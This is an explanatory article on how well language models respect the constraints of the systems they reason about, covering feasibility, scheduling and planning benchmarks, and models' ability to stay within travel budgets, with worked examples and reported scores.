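# Whether AI systems respect the structural constraints of the systems they reason about

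## What does it mean for a model to respect a system's structure?

A structural constraint is a relation that every possible state or history of a system must satisfy. For example, a warehouse cannot ship goods it never received, and two candidates for one seat cannot both win it. Such constraints are useful for judging predictions and plans because they expose some errors before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who knows nothing about the warehouse's customers can still reject a plan that ships more goods than the warehouse will have.

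People now bring many problems of this sort to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions, write code and draft plans. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a search engine and seeing each result before it takes the next step. A checker is a program that tests whether an answer satisfies the constraints, and a solver is a program that searches for a feasible or best answer to a formally stated problem. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) used both on 200 business planning problems. A solver called Gurobi found the best answer to each problem and proved that no better one existed, and a checker then tested the models' answers against every constraint.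 The models had to give direct answers, written without running code or calling a solver.

One reason to expect language models to violate a system's constraints is that they produce plausible continuations of their prompts, as *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) points out. Plausibility is enough for a first draft of a letter, but a delivery schedule has to be possible to carry out.

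### The feasible set

A problem's feasible set contains every answer that the problem's format allows and that breaks no constraint. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2025) defines this precisely for travel planning. A plan consists of variables, such as lunch on day one, and each variable has a domain of possible values, such as the restaurants available in that city on that day. Each constraint specifies which variables it covers and which combinations of their values it allows. For example, the rule against eating at the same restaurant twice covers every meal of the trip and allows only combinations in which every meal is at a different restaurant. A feasible plan gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. Sometimes no such plan exists, and then the only correct answer is to report that.

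Many constraints are equalities. Stock at the end of a month equals stock at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out. A company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. In physics, conserved quantities are totals that stay the same while the system changes, such as the energy in a perfectly sealed and insulated box. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding errors in the optimisation models that language models write, has a category for models that lack the equation linking one month's stock to the next. Without that equation, a plan can keep each month's production within capacity and still use goods that nobody made or delivered.

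Other constraints are inequalities. Spending may not exceed the budget, and a lorry's load may not exceed its capacity. Some concern order in time, as when plaster has to dry before it is painted. Contests between two rivals are symmetric. If draws are impossible, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A sum to 1, so swapping the names in the question should change the answer from p to 1 − p.

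Equality constraints are usually a more revealing test than inequalities. A planner that tends to pick cheap hotels will meet many budgets without adding up any prices, but plausible numbers chosen separately will rarely sum to exactly the required total.

### A league of four teams

When four teams play each other once with no draws, each of the six games produces exactly one win, so the teams' win totals always sum to 6. Their expected wins, which are averages over all possible seasons, must therefore also sum to 6. A forecast of 2.4, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.9 expected wins sums to 6.6. Each number looks reasonable alone, but no set of beliefs about the six games can produce all four.

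Win totals can also sum to the right number and still be impossible. Totals of 3, 3, 0 and 0 sum to 6, but two teams cannot both win all three of their games, because they play each other. The mathematician H. G. Landau found the complete test in 1953, and *The Geometry of Random Tournaments* (Kolesnik and Sanchez, 2020) gives a short proof of it. Whole-number win totals are possible exactly when they sum to the number of games and every group of k teams has at least k(k−1)/2 wins between them. The members of a group play k(k−1)/2 games against one another, and one of them wins each game, so all possible totals pass the test. It is harder to prove that all totals that pass come from some possible set of results. Ten years after Landau, J. W. Moon showed that the same conditions determine exactly which expected win totals are possible.

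For four teams this comes to 15 conditions: one for the total and a minimum for each of the 14 smaller groups.

| Expected wins | Total | Weakest two together | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 1.9, 1.4, 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 | No: the total is not 6 |
| 2.7, 2.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.8 | No: the weakest two must share at least 1 win |
| 2.25, 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

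### Accurate, feasible, and able to state the rule

The last row of the table, which forecasts 1.5 wins for everyone, is feasible but nearly useless. Suppose the true expected wins are 2.3, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7. That forecast misses by 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, while the impossible forecast in the first row misses by only 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. An impossible forecast can therefore be more accurate than a feasible one.

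It is tempting to get both by moving an impossible forecast to the nearest possible one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, work through a small case. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5, which cannot be right, since every win by 5 is also a win by 1. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair has spoiled it. (The total squared error still falls in that case, from 0.04 to 0.025, but this is no comfort to someone who only cared about the first question.)

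Yuan and colleagues then tried several repairs on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by 2.8%. A language model that reconciled the forecasts with no extra training also removed every violation, but it made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The model they trained to reconcile forecasts improved the score the most, by 9.3%, even though it left some inconsistency in place.

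Similarly, whether a plan satisfies the constraints is separate from how good its result is. The best model in ConstraintBench, GPT-5.2-pro, produced feasible plans for 65.0% of the problems, and those plans averaged 95.2% of the best possible result. Its plans mostly either broke a constraint or came close to the optimum. But on facility-location problems, all its plans were feasible and none came within 0.1% of the optimum.

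Being able to state the rule is a third thing, and weak evidence for either of the others. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that fitted it. The 40% figure is limited evidence here, because the models are old and the concepts are mostly not structural constraints. But later work reports the same pattern. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy at the end of long conversations, yet some of those conversations had produced ideas that broke them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a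 similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes down the correct algorithm and then fails to carry it out by hand. Running the written program avoids the problem. In the league example, a model with this fault could correctly explain why the wins must sum to 6 and then give a total of 6.6.

### Stated and implied, hard and soft

People who ask for a league forecast don't add that the wins must sum to 6, because the format of the competition implies it. Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction for travel planning. Explicit constraints come from the request or from search results, such as a hotel's minimum stay, while implicit ones come from common sense and physical fact. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro could keep to the dates and the budget but still leave out lunch after a 9 a.m. arrival, or send the traveller to a restaurant in another city.

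Implied constraints are hard to test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that most language models answer "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have noticed this, or it may favour the cautious option. Removing the constraint and checking whether the answer changes can distinguish the two. This comparison showed that ordinary accuracy overstated how well all ten models they evaluated handled such constraints.

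Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, ran a similar comparison on 14 models. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did 11 to 33 percentage points worse when the constraint was removed, because they kept applying it. Respecting a system's structure therefore includes not assuming structure that the system lacks. Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, made the opposite mistake and missed constraints that did apply. Stating the constraint explicitly helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral sentence of the same length, it added 29 points for Llama-4 but only 2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

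The other distinction is between hard and soft constraints. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) defines a hard constraint as one that returns 0 or 1 and a soft constraint as one that returns a score. The planner should maximise the expected score while almost always meeting the hard constraints, which alone determine feasibility. The two kinds are easy to confuse in practice because systems often handle a hard constraint by subtracting points for breaking it. A system that optimises points may then accept the penalty to get a better hotel. That trade is sensible if the constraint is a preference, but wrong if it is a legal limit on working hours. Dai and colleagues object to prompts on the same grounds, since an instruction in a prompt does not enforce compliance.

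A planner cannot know in advance exactly what a trip will cost, so Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, require that the total stay within the budget with a probability of at least 90%. This is still a hard constraint, but it applies to the probability rather than the final cost.

### Why the whole is harder than the parts

Every number in the 6.6 forecast passes any test that looks at one team at a time. The error exists only in the sum.

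Dev and colleagues give a practical example. A traveller wants four days in Lisbon for at most $2,800. One program plans the itinerary, another the budget and a third the packing. Each program is sound on its own, but the sights, flights and hotel all draw on the same money, so only some of the plans in which every part satisfies its own constraints also stay within the shared limit. Working one after another, the three programs broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a feasible plan. They were conventional planning programs, so the failure does not depend on a weakness specific to language models. When every cost line got its own 90% safety bound, the plans never overran, but only 30% of requests got a plan, compared with 60% under a single bound on the joint total.

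An agent working alone faces a similar difficulty because it makes its choices one at a time. Bui and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that used search tools to plan five-day trips one day after another. The plans were within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% of the time on day 5. They attribute the fall to the model attending less to the budget as search results accumulate. Some of the fall would happen anyway, since spending adds up over the trip. But their own system, which plans the days in parallel and keeps a shared ledger that rejects any purchase over the limit, was still within budget 91% of the time on day 5, so most of the fall was avoidable.

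*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs and used about three times that many. Each run had a good reason behind it, but no agent was responsible for the count.

The number of constraints matters as well as their reach. In ConstraintBench's crew assignment problems, each constraint is easy to satisfy alone, but qualifications, coverage and workload limits all apply to the same hours. On average, 0.8% of the six models' answers to these problems were feasible, compared with 85.0% for facility location.

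### Measuring a violation

The violation rate is the share of constraints that an answer breaks. The 6.6 forecast breaks one of 15 constraints, so its violation rate is only about 7%, even though the forecast cannot be true. Many studies therefore also report a feasibility rate, the share of answers that break no constraints.

Definitions vary, which matters when comparing studies. *SCHEDBench* (2026), a scheduling benchmark, measures hard-constraint violations per assignment. This figure can exceed 1 because one assignment can break several rules. A model can break few rules by making few assignments, so the benchmark also measures coverage, the proportion of required assignments the model made. *OPT-Engine* (2026) counts an answer as feasible only if it also has the right number of variables.

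An average over constraints can hide which kind a model failed. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested models on running a power grid at the lowest cost. Every model satisfied about 55 to 60% of the constraints, whether it had 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, and whether or not it was a reasoning model. The models largely failed the equations for how power flows through the grid, which made up about 40% of the constraints, and they all satisfied much the same easy constraints among the rest.

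The other measure is the distance from the feasible set, the smallest change that would make the answer possible. For the 6.6 forecast, the nearest possible one takes 0.15 wins off every team, which gives the third row of the table and a straight-line distance of 0.3. The forecast of 2.7, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.3 also breaks one condition of 15, so it has the same violation rate, but moving 0.1 wins from each of the top two teams to each of the bottom two repairs it, a distance of 0.2. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), on neural networks that must obey mathematical conditions, reports the share of test points in violation, the average shortfall and the worst shortfall together. Doing the same would be sensible for language models. For probabilities, violations can also be measured in money by the arbitrage profit, which is the amount a bettor could guarantee, per unit staked,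 against the stated odds.

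## Can models write schedules and plans in which nothing clashes?

A schedule can go wrong in far more places than a forecast of four teams' wins, because any two tasks that need the same machine may clash. Take a workshop with one saw, one paint booth and orders for a table and a chair. The table needs 3 hours at the saw and then 2 in the booth. The chair needs 2 hours at the saw and then 4 in the booth. Each machine takes one piece at a time, and a step runs to its end once it has started. This is a small job-shop problem. In general, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, each step occupies a particular machine for a fixed time, and the answer is a start time for every step. For example:

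| Step | Starts at hour | Ends at hour |
|---|---|---|
| Table, saw | 0 | 3 |
| Table, booth | 3 | 5 |
| Chair, saw | 2 | 4 |
| Chair, booth | 5 | 9 |

The schedule sends both pieces through the saw before the booth, and the booth takes them one after the other. Its only fault is that both pieces are at the saw between hours 2 and 3. Starting the chair at hour 3 removes the clash, and the work still finishes at hour 9. If the chair goes first, everything finishes at hour 8. That is the earliest possible finish, because the booth has 6 hours of work and cannot start until a piece has spent at least 2 hours at the saw.

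The workshop has only four rules, two about order and two about sharing a machine. A standard test problem with ten jobs and five machines has 50 steps and 265 rules: 40 about order and 225 about sharing, one for each pair of steps that need the same machine. A model that got each rule right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would write a feasible schedule only about 7% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can break few rules and still almost never produce a feasible schedule.

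A model can also avoid every clash by finishing each job before starting the next, which matters for interpreting the scores below. This takes only repeated addition, but in the ten-job problem the resulting schedule lasts 2,507 hours, against 590 for the best known one.

### Projects that share people and equipment

In a project, the tasks form a web rather than separate chains, and several tasks can use a resource at once. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) sets out the two basic rules. If task i has to come before task j, then sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ, where s is a start time and p a duration. For every resource r and every moment t, the tasks running at t must together use at most cᵣ(t), the capacity of r at that moment. A job shop is roughly the case where every capacity is 1.

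Capacity limits make schedules harder to check. Suppose three rooms each need one electrician for the day, but the firm has only two electricians. The firm can do any two rooms on the same day, so a planner who compares tasks only in pairs will not notice that there are too few electricians for all three.

Some projects let a task be done in different modes, for instance by two painters in four days or four painters in two. Others have resources that run out, like the money in a travel budget.

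### Thirteen models answering directly

*SCHEDBench* contains 1,132 scheduling problems from research libraries, some of them decades old. Most are job shops and projects, and the rest are nurse rosters and university timetables. Fixed templates, rather than a language model, turned each problem into prose. For example, the ten-job problem above became a film production with ten scenes and five crew stations. Two annotators compared 100 of the texts with the original data and found no errors.

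Each of 13 models was given each problem once. It was instructed to write only the schedule, starting with the first line, with no explanation, reasoning, code or tools. A checker then tested the schedule against every hard constraint. The table gives the percentage of schedules that were feasible when the names, phrasing and order of constraints in the prose were all changed at once.

| Family | Problems | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.5 | Best other model |
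|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 262 | 14.5 | 98.1 | 45.8 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Projects, one mode | 400 | 3.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Projects, several modes | 300 | 17.5 | 56.7 | 49.7 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Nurse rosters, competition set | 69 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 69.6 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Nurse rosters, library set | 80 | 29.2 | 91.2 | 85.0 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| University timetables | 21 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 9.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
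| All | 1,132 | 15.2 | 55.9 | 29.5 (Gemini 3 Flash) |

GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 257 of 262 job-shop problems, including all 80 of the hardest. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced none. Feasible schedules are easy to find, since doing one job at a time always works. But the prompt asked for the shortest schedule, and these seven models presumably tried to pack the work tightly and lost track of which machine was free.

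The models did even worse on projects with one mode, although the same workaround is available there. Size seems to be the main reason. These projects have 32 to 122 tasks, and on those with 90 or more, GPT-5.5 scored 4% and the average was 0.3%. Projects with several modes have only 12 to 32 tasks, though having to choose a mode for each task should make them harder. The average on these projects fell from 33.0% for the smallest to 5.8% for the largest.

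The two sets of nurse rosters look alike but gave very different results. On a plainly worded version of the competition set, nine of the 13 models had exactly the same score, 45 rosters out of 69, so that set does little to tell models apart. Many of its rules are preferences, and breaking them only adds penalty points. The library set has far fewer constraints, about 30 per problem on average, yet six models never produced a feasible roster for it. One difference is that its shifts need an exact number of nurses, while the competition templates set a minimum. A model can meet a minimum by assigning extra nurses, but it has to keep count to match an exact number on every shift of every day. This fits the earlier point that equalities are the more revealing test.

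Nearly every model did badly on university timetables. The week has a fixed number of periods, so a model can't avoid clashes by making the schedule longer. GPT-5.5 solved one of 21 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved two.

Some feasible schedules were poor. Half of GPT-5.5's were within 10.5% of the best known result, but the average gap was 740.6%, so a few must have been many times worse.

### The same problem in other words

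Some of these failures come from how the problems are worded. *SCHEDBench* also has plain versions of 470 problems, with standard names and the constraints in their original order. The average feasibility rate fell from 26.1% on these versions to 21.5% when the wording was changed in every way at once. GPT-5.5 fell much further, from 84.0% to 61.5%, with nearly all of the loss on project scheduling. Its score on one-mode projects dropped from 82% to 20%, while its job-shop score stayed at 98%.

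To find out which change made the models do worse, the researchers made three more versions of the 470 problems. One shuffled the order of the constraints, one moved the problem to a new setting with new names, and one paraphrased the sentences. They measured the absolute change in each model's violations per assignment. (The flawed workshop schedule has one violation over four assignments, or 0.25.) The median change across models was 0.045 for shuffling and 0.031 for each of the other two. Increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average signed change would have been close to zero.

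Interpreting a number like 0.045 requires knowing how much the results vary anyway. The researchers therefore produced three random renderings of 150 problems under each condition and measured the noise floor, which is the typical difference between two renderings of the same kind. They counted a change as real only if its median shift was reliably above this floor, judged by a 95% confidence interval.

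Shuffling passed this test for five models: Llama 4 Maverick (0.116), Llama 3.3 (0.091), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.072), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.062) and GPT-5.4 (0.041). Paraphrasing passed it only for Llama 4 Maverick, and renaming did not pass it for any model.

Names and phrasing can still matter. The models ran at temperature 0, which always picks the likeliest next word, so most of the noise floor is presumably the models reacting to another change of wording. A model that ignored wording would have a noise floor and a shift of zero, and only GPT-5.5 came near that. The renaming test shows only that going from standard labels to a themed setting changes the answers no more than going from one themed setting to another. Shuffling is different, because for five models the original order was special. That order may be easier to follow, since it lists jobs and tasks in sequence.

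GPT-5.5's median shift in violation rate was zero under each of the three changes, yet the three together caused it to fail on more than a fifth of the problems. The median can be zero even when results change on many problems, and paraphrasing changed the violation rate on at least a quarter of them. Without feasibility rates for the separate changes, it is hard to tell whether the loss came from one of them or from the combination.

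### What "default" meant

*SCHEDBench* ran its models at their default settings and does not list how much each one reasoned. Hidden reasoning was possible even though the visible answer could contain only a schedule, and the default amount varies widely between models. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium effort, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.5*. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini default to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.4 mini*. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives high as the general default for the Gemini 3 series, and a later Google page confirms it for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which *SCHEDBench* used. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal, which is close to no thinking.

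The other settings are less certain. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* indicates that developers have to request thinking on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older Claude models, so these models probably answered without it. According to SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.5's model card lists thinking as the default, but Alibaba's own service may have had a different one. The two Llama models have no thinking mode.

| Model | Default reasoning | Feasible schedules, full rewording (%) |
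|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | High | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, 397B, 122B | Probably on | 25.0, 24.3, 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Probably off | 12.8, 8.9, 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | None available | 4.9, 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 3.7 |

If those guesses are right, all five models that reasoned scored higher than all eight that did not. The lack of reasoning is the best explanation for the benchmark's strangest result, that GPT-5.4 came last, behind a much older Llama model. OpenAI advises developers who run GPT-5.4 without reasoning to have it outline its steps before answering, but the benchmark's instructions ruled that out, so GPT-5.4 had to choose its first start time immediately. It did several times better when it could write a program to find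 the schedule, so it must have understood many of the problems it failed.

Reasoning doesn't explain all the differences in scores. The five models that probably reasoned ranged from 14.3% to 55.9%, and the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored higher than the one with 122 billion. GPT-5.5 is also newer than GPT-5.4, so reasoning effort can't account for all of the 52-point gap between them. The same test run today would measure something different, because Claude Sonnet 5 has thinking on by default, according to AWS.

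### Project schedules from reasoning models

An earlier test supports the view that reasoning matters. Jain and Wetter gave nine mid-2025 models, most of them reasoning models, project-scheduling problems to solve in one answer without tools. The problems came in 200 levels, each adding one rule about the order of tasks. When these were the only rules, Grok 4, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced feasible schedules 95 to 98% of the time.

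Jain and Wetter then added periods when a resource was unavailable, earliest starts and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that could not overlap. They wrote half of these harder problems as abstract task lists and half as a data centre move, in which crews shut down racks of servers, drive them to another building and reinstall them. Across both halves, GPT-5 produced a feasible schedule 84.7% of the time, o3 66.0%, Grok 4 48.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, 0.5%. Deadlines can rule out doing one task at a time, so GPT-5's result is impressive next to the 1% or less that GPT-5.4 scored on projects in SCHEDBench, although the problems differ.

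The models ranked differently on the data-centre version. On a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the later levels more weight, o3 fell from 0.931 on the abstract lists to 0.214 on the data centre. GPT-5 fell from 0.924 to 0.661, and Grok 4 rose from 0.183 to 0.483. Jain and Wetter read this as a failure to carry skill over from clean puzzles to realistic settings. At least part of the change may have a simpler cause, which is that the two versions are difficult in different ways. The sample abstract problem has 12 tasks, and more than two thirds of the possible pairs are not allowed to overlap. Most tasks therefore have to run one after another, and the main difficulty is finding the right order. In the data-centre sample, every rack depends on the same forklift and the same convoy, and the convoy is unavailable for two stretches, so timing matters more.

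The models also failed in different ways. Among o3's invalid schedules, 93.7% were classed as starting a task before an earlier one had finished. For Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most common error was scheduling two tasks at the same time when they could not overlap, at 48.4% and 45.4%.

Plans for agents that use software tools show similar errors, though the evidence is weaker because a language model did the grading. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write complete plans in advance. The grader found broken constraints in 16.4% of GPT-5's plans and 24.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some tasks were impossible because their constraints contradicted each other. GPT-5 correctly refused 80% of those and Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

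### When language models could not plan

A schedule assigns times to a known list of tasks. In classical planning, the planner also has to find the steps. It starts from a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. For example, a truck in Paris can drive to a city only if a road connects the two, and after the drive it is no longer in Paris. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and a checker can verify it step by step.

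From 2023, several influential studies concluded that language models could not reliably write schedules and plans without clashes. The best-known test was PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published that year. It includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. The models of the time often failed, even though the puzzles had at most 5 blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. When the researchers replaced the puzzle's meaningful names with arbitrary ones, the models failed almost completely.

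The renaming was central to the argument. A planning program works the same way whether an action is called "stack" or a random string, because it uses only the action's conditions and effects. A model that fails when the names change must have been relying on familiar words, perhaps on puzzles it had seen in training. Critics therefore described language models as pattern matchers that write fluent plans without working out the consequences of each step. Asking the models to reason aloud didn't fix the problem, nor did extra training on planning problems. In 2024 a position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in its title that language models can't plan but can help other programs to plan, which was fair for the models available then.

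Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* with newer models and much harder problems, including some Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models could not have seen them before. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The models ran at default settings, except that most used a low temperature. Each prompt contained the problem in the formal language that planning programs use, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The three planning programs had 30 minutes per task. Any valid plan counted, however long.

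| Model or planning program | Solved, of 360 | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In under three years, OpenAI's models went from solving no planning problems to matching LAMA, a standard planning program. Most of the improvement came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute it to GPT-5's training in reasoning. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

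The results on the scrambled tasks are fairly good evidence against the older argument, at least for the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks out of 245. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle from its structure alone. For instance, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, when every word in the description was a random string. In those cases it may still have drawn on memory. But it lost only 7 tasks in the four of eight domains that it never recognised. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the names still mattered a good deal.

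Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planning programs is less solid. The three programs have different strengths, and between them they solved at least 253 tasks, more than the model did. The model did much better where plans repeat a pattern, as in making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23), but much worse at coordinating several planetary rovers (16 to 31). The programs also run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while the models need racks of specialised chips.

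### Why the two sets of results look so different

In the planning study, the best model beats programs that specialists have refined for years, but in SCHEDBench most models cannot avoid scheduling two jobs on the same machine at once. The studies have no model in common, so any comparison is indirect, but several differences between them suggest the same explanation for the gap in results.

The planning tasks are less strict. Actions happen one at a time, so no two can clash, and a wasteful plan counts as much as an efficient one. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often took advantage of this by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. SCHEDBench also accepted wasteful schedules as feasible, such as running one job at a time, but its prompt asked for short ones, and packing work tightly leads to clashes.

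Planning gets much harder for models when they must find the shortest plan and follow added rules along the way. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks described in everyday language. In one example, reaching a red ball in another room took 4 actions without added rules, and 14 when the agent also had to keep a door locked, visit a room and then deliver a box. In Blocksworld, o3 found the shortest plan for 76% of tasks with one added rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. With ten rules, most models usually failed to write any working plan, even a longer one, and typical errors included picking up an object the agent was not facing. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones.

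Still, models can write workable schedules even when resources are tightly shared. GPT-5.5 had almost no clashes in its job-shop schedules, and GPT-5 handled most of Jain and Wetter's projects.

Wording matters too, though probably less. The planning study gave models a formal description that states every condition explicitly, whereas SCHEDBench spreads hundreds of constraints over pages of prose. The strongest evidence that prose can substantially lower scores is GPT-5.5's fall from 82% to 20% on one-mode projects. But GPT-5.4 scored only 11.5% on the plain version, so wording cannot explain why it ranked near the bottom.

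The remaining differences are in the models and their settings. SCHEDBench included no Gemini Pro model, only the lighter Flash and Flash-Lite. Model generation alone explains little, since GPT-5.4 did far worse on its own test than the older GPT-5 did on either of the others. Reasoning effort fits the pattern better. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at high effort by default, and on the scrambled planning tasks it sometimes used up its whole limit of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Most of the models in SCHEDBench wrote their schedules with little or no hidden reasoning. Running GPT-5.4 on the same schedules at high effort would test this explanation, but SCHEDBench leaves longer reasoning to future work.

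Even a model that solves as many tasks as the planning programs can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one, whereas a sound planning program returns no plan when it fails. Corrêa and colleagues therefore had to run every plan through a separate checker to find out which were valid.

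## Do models stay within a budget?

A clash in a schedule has a place and a time, such as the saw between hours 2 and 3. An overspent budget often has neither, because no single purchase is wrong. Suppose a traveller has $900 for a three-day trip and makes these bookings in order, none of them refundable:

| Purchase | Price ($) | Running total ($) | Money left ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight out | 180 | 180 | 720 |
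| Hotel, two nights | 300 | 480 | 420 |
| Museum and dinner, day 1 | 90 | 570 | 330 |
| Guided tour, day 2 | 140 | 710 | 190 |
| Dinner, day 2 | 60 | 770 | 130 |
| Flight home | 180 | 950 | −50 |

The traveller could afford each purchase before the flight home when it was made, but still needed dinner and the flight. If the cheapest dinner in town costs $20, the trip could no longer be completed within budget after the guided tour, because the $710 already spent, $20 for dinner and $180 for the flight add up to $910.

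A purchase leaves enough money for the rest of the trip only if S + m ≤ B, where B is the budget, S is the total spent including that purchase, and m is the least that everything still needed will cost. Comparing the price with the money left is too weak a test because it ignores m. To work out m, the planner has to look ahead to everything left to buy, including things whose prices it may not have looked up yet. The budget therefore links purchases that are otherwise unrelated, such as a tour and the flight home.

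A model that is only drafting a plan can go back and pick a cheaper hotel, but an agent that pays as it goes can't, and it often doesn't know how many purchases it will need to make.

### TravelPlanner and its first scores

TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Jian Xie and colleagues published in 2024, tests the problem on paper. An agent receives a request, searches databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, and writes a plan for three, five or seven days. Bui and colleagues report that it contains 1,225 requests, for groups of one to eight people with budgets from $900 to $23,800. A checker tests each plan against five hard constraints, such as the budget and the type of accommodation, and eight common-sense constraints, such as varied meals. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) lists the official scores, which include the satisfaction of individual constraints and a final pass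 rate that counts only plans with no faults.

The best-known early result was a final pass rate of 0.6%, from a GPT-4 Turbo agent that searched first and planned afterwards. *TREK*, a later travel benchmark by Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites this result. The figure is now out of date, and it never measured budgeting alone, because a plan could fail on any of the 13 constraints.

### Budgets in newer travel tests

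*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores the budget separately. Its 1,150 requests cover ten cities in China. The evaluation simulates each trip with real travel times and estimated queues, then checks the cost, opening hours, connections, number of beds and whether any attractions are invented. A plan meets the budget only if its total cost is strictly within it.

Seven models wrote plans without tools: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Each stayed within the budget in fewer than 40% of its plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, did so in 31.1%, and GPT-4o did so in 38.3% when it answered directly. Asking the models to reason aloud, or to criticise and revise their plans, did not consistently improve the results.

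Most of the budgets were achievable. A conventional program that put the budget first stayed within it in 92.2% of cases, and another that could overspend moderately to include better sights stayed within it in 62.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the models' failures partly to a lack of tools, which left them without detailed prices or reliable arithmetic. When they ran Claude Code, an agent that can use tools, with a Claude 4.6 model, 57.0% of the plans were within budget. Some of that gain may come from the newer model.

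Overspending on trips has become much rarer with more recent models and proper search tools. Qi and colleagues gave 15 agents a database of invented but consistent flights, hotels, sights and hire cars, and allowed up to 15 searches per request. GPT-5.6 went over budget on 5.3% of tasks, Kimi-K2.5 on 8.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.6%. The highest rate was 56.7%, for Qwen3-Next-80B. The search tools could sort flights and hotels by price and filter them by maximum price, which probably helped a good deal.

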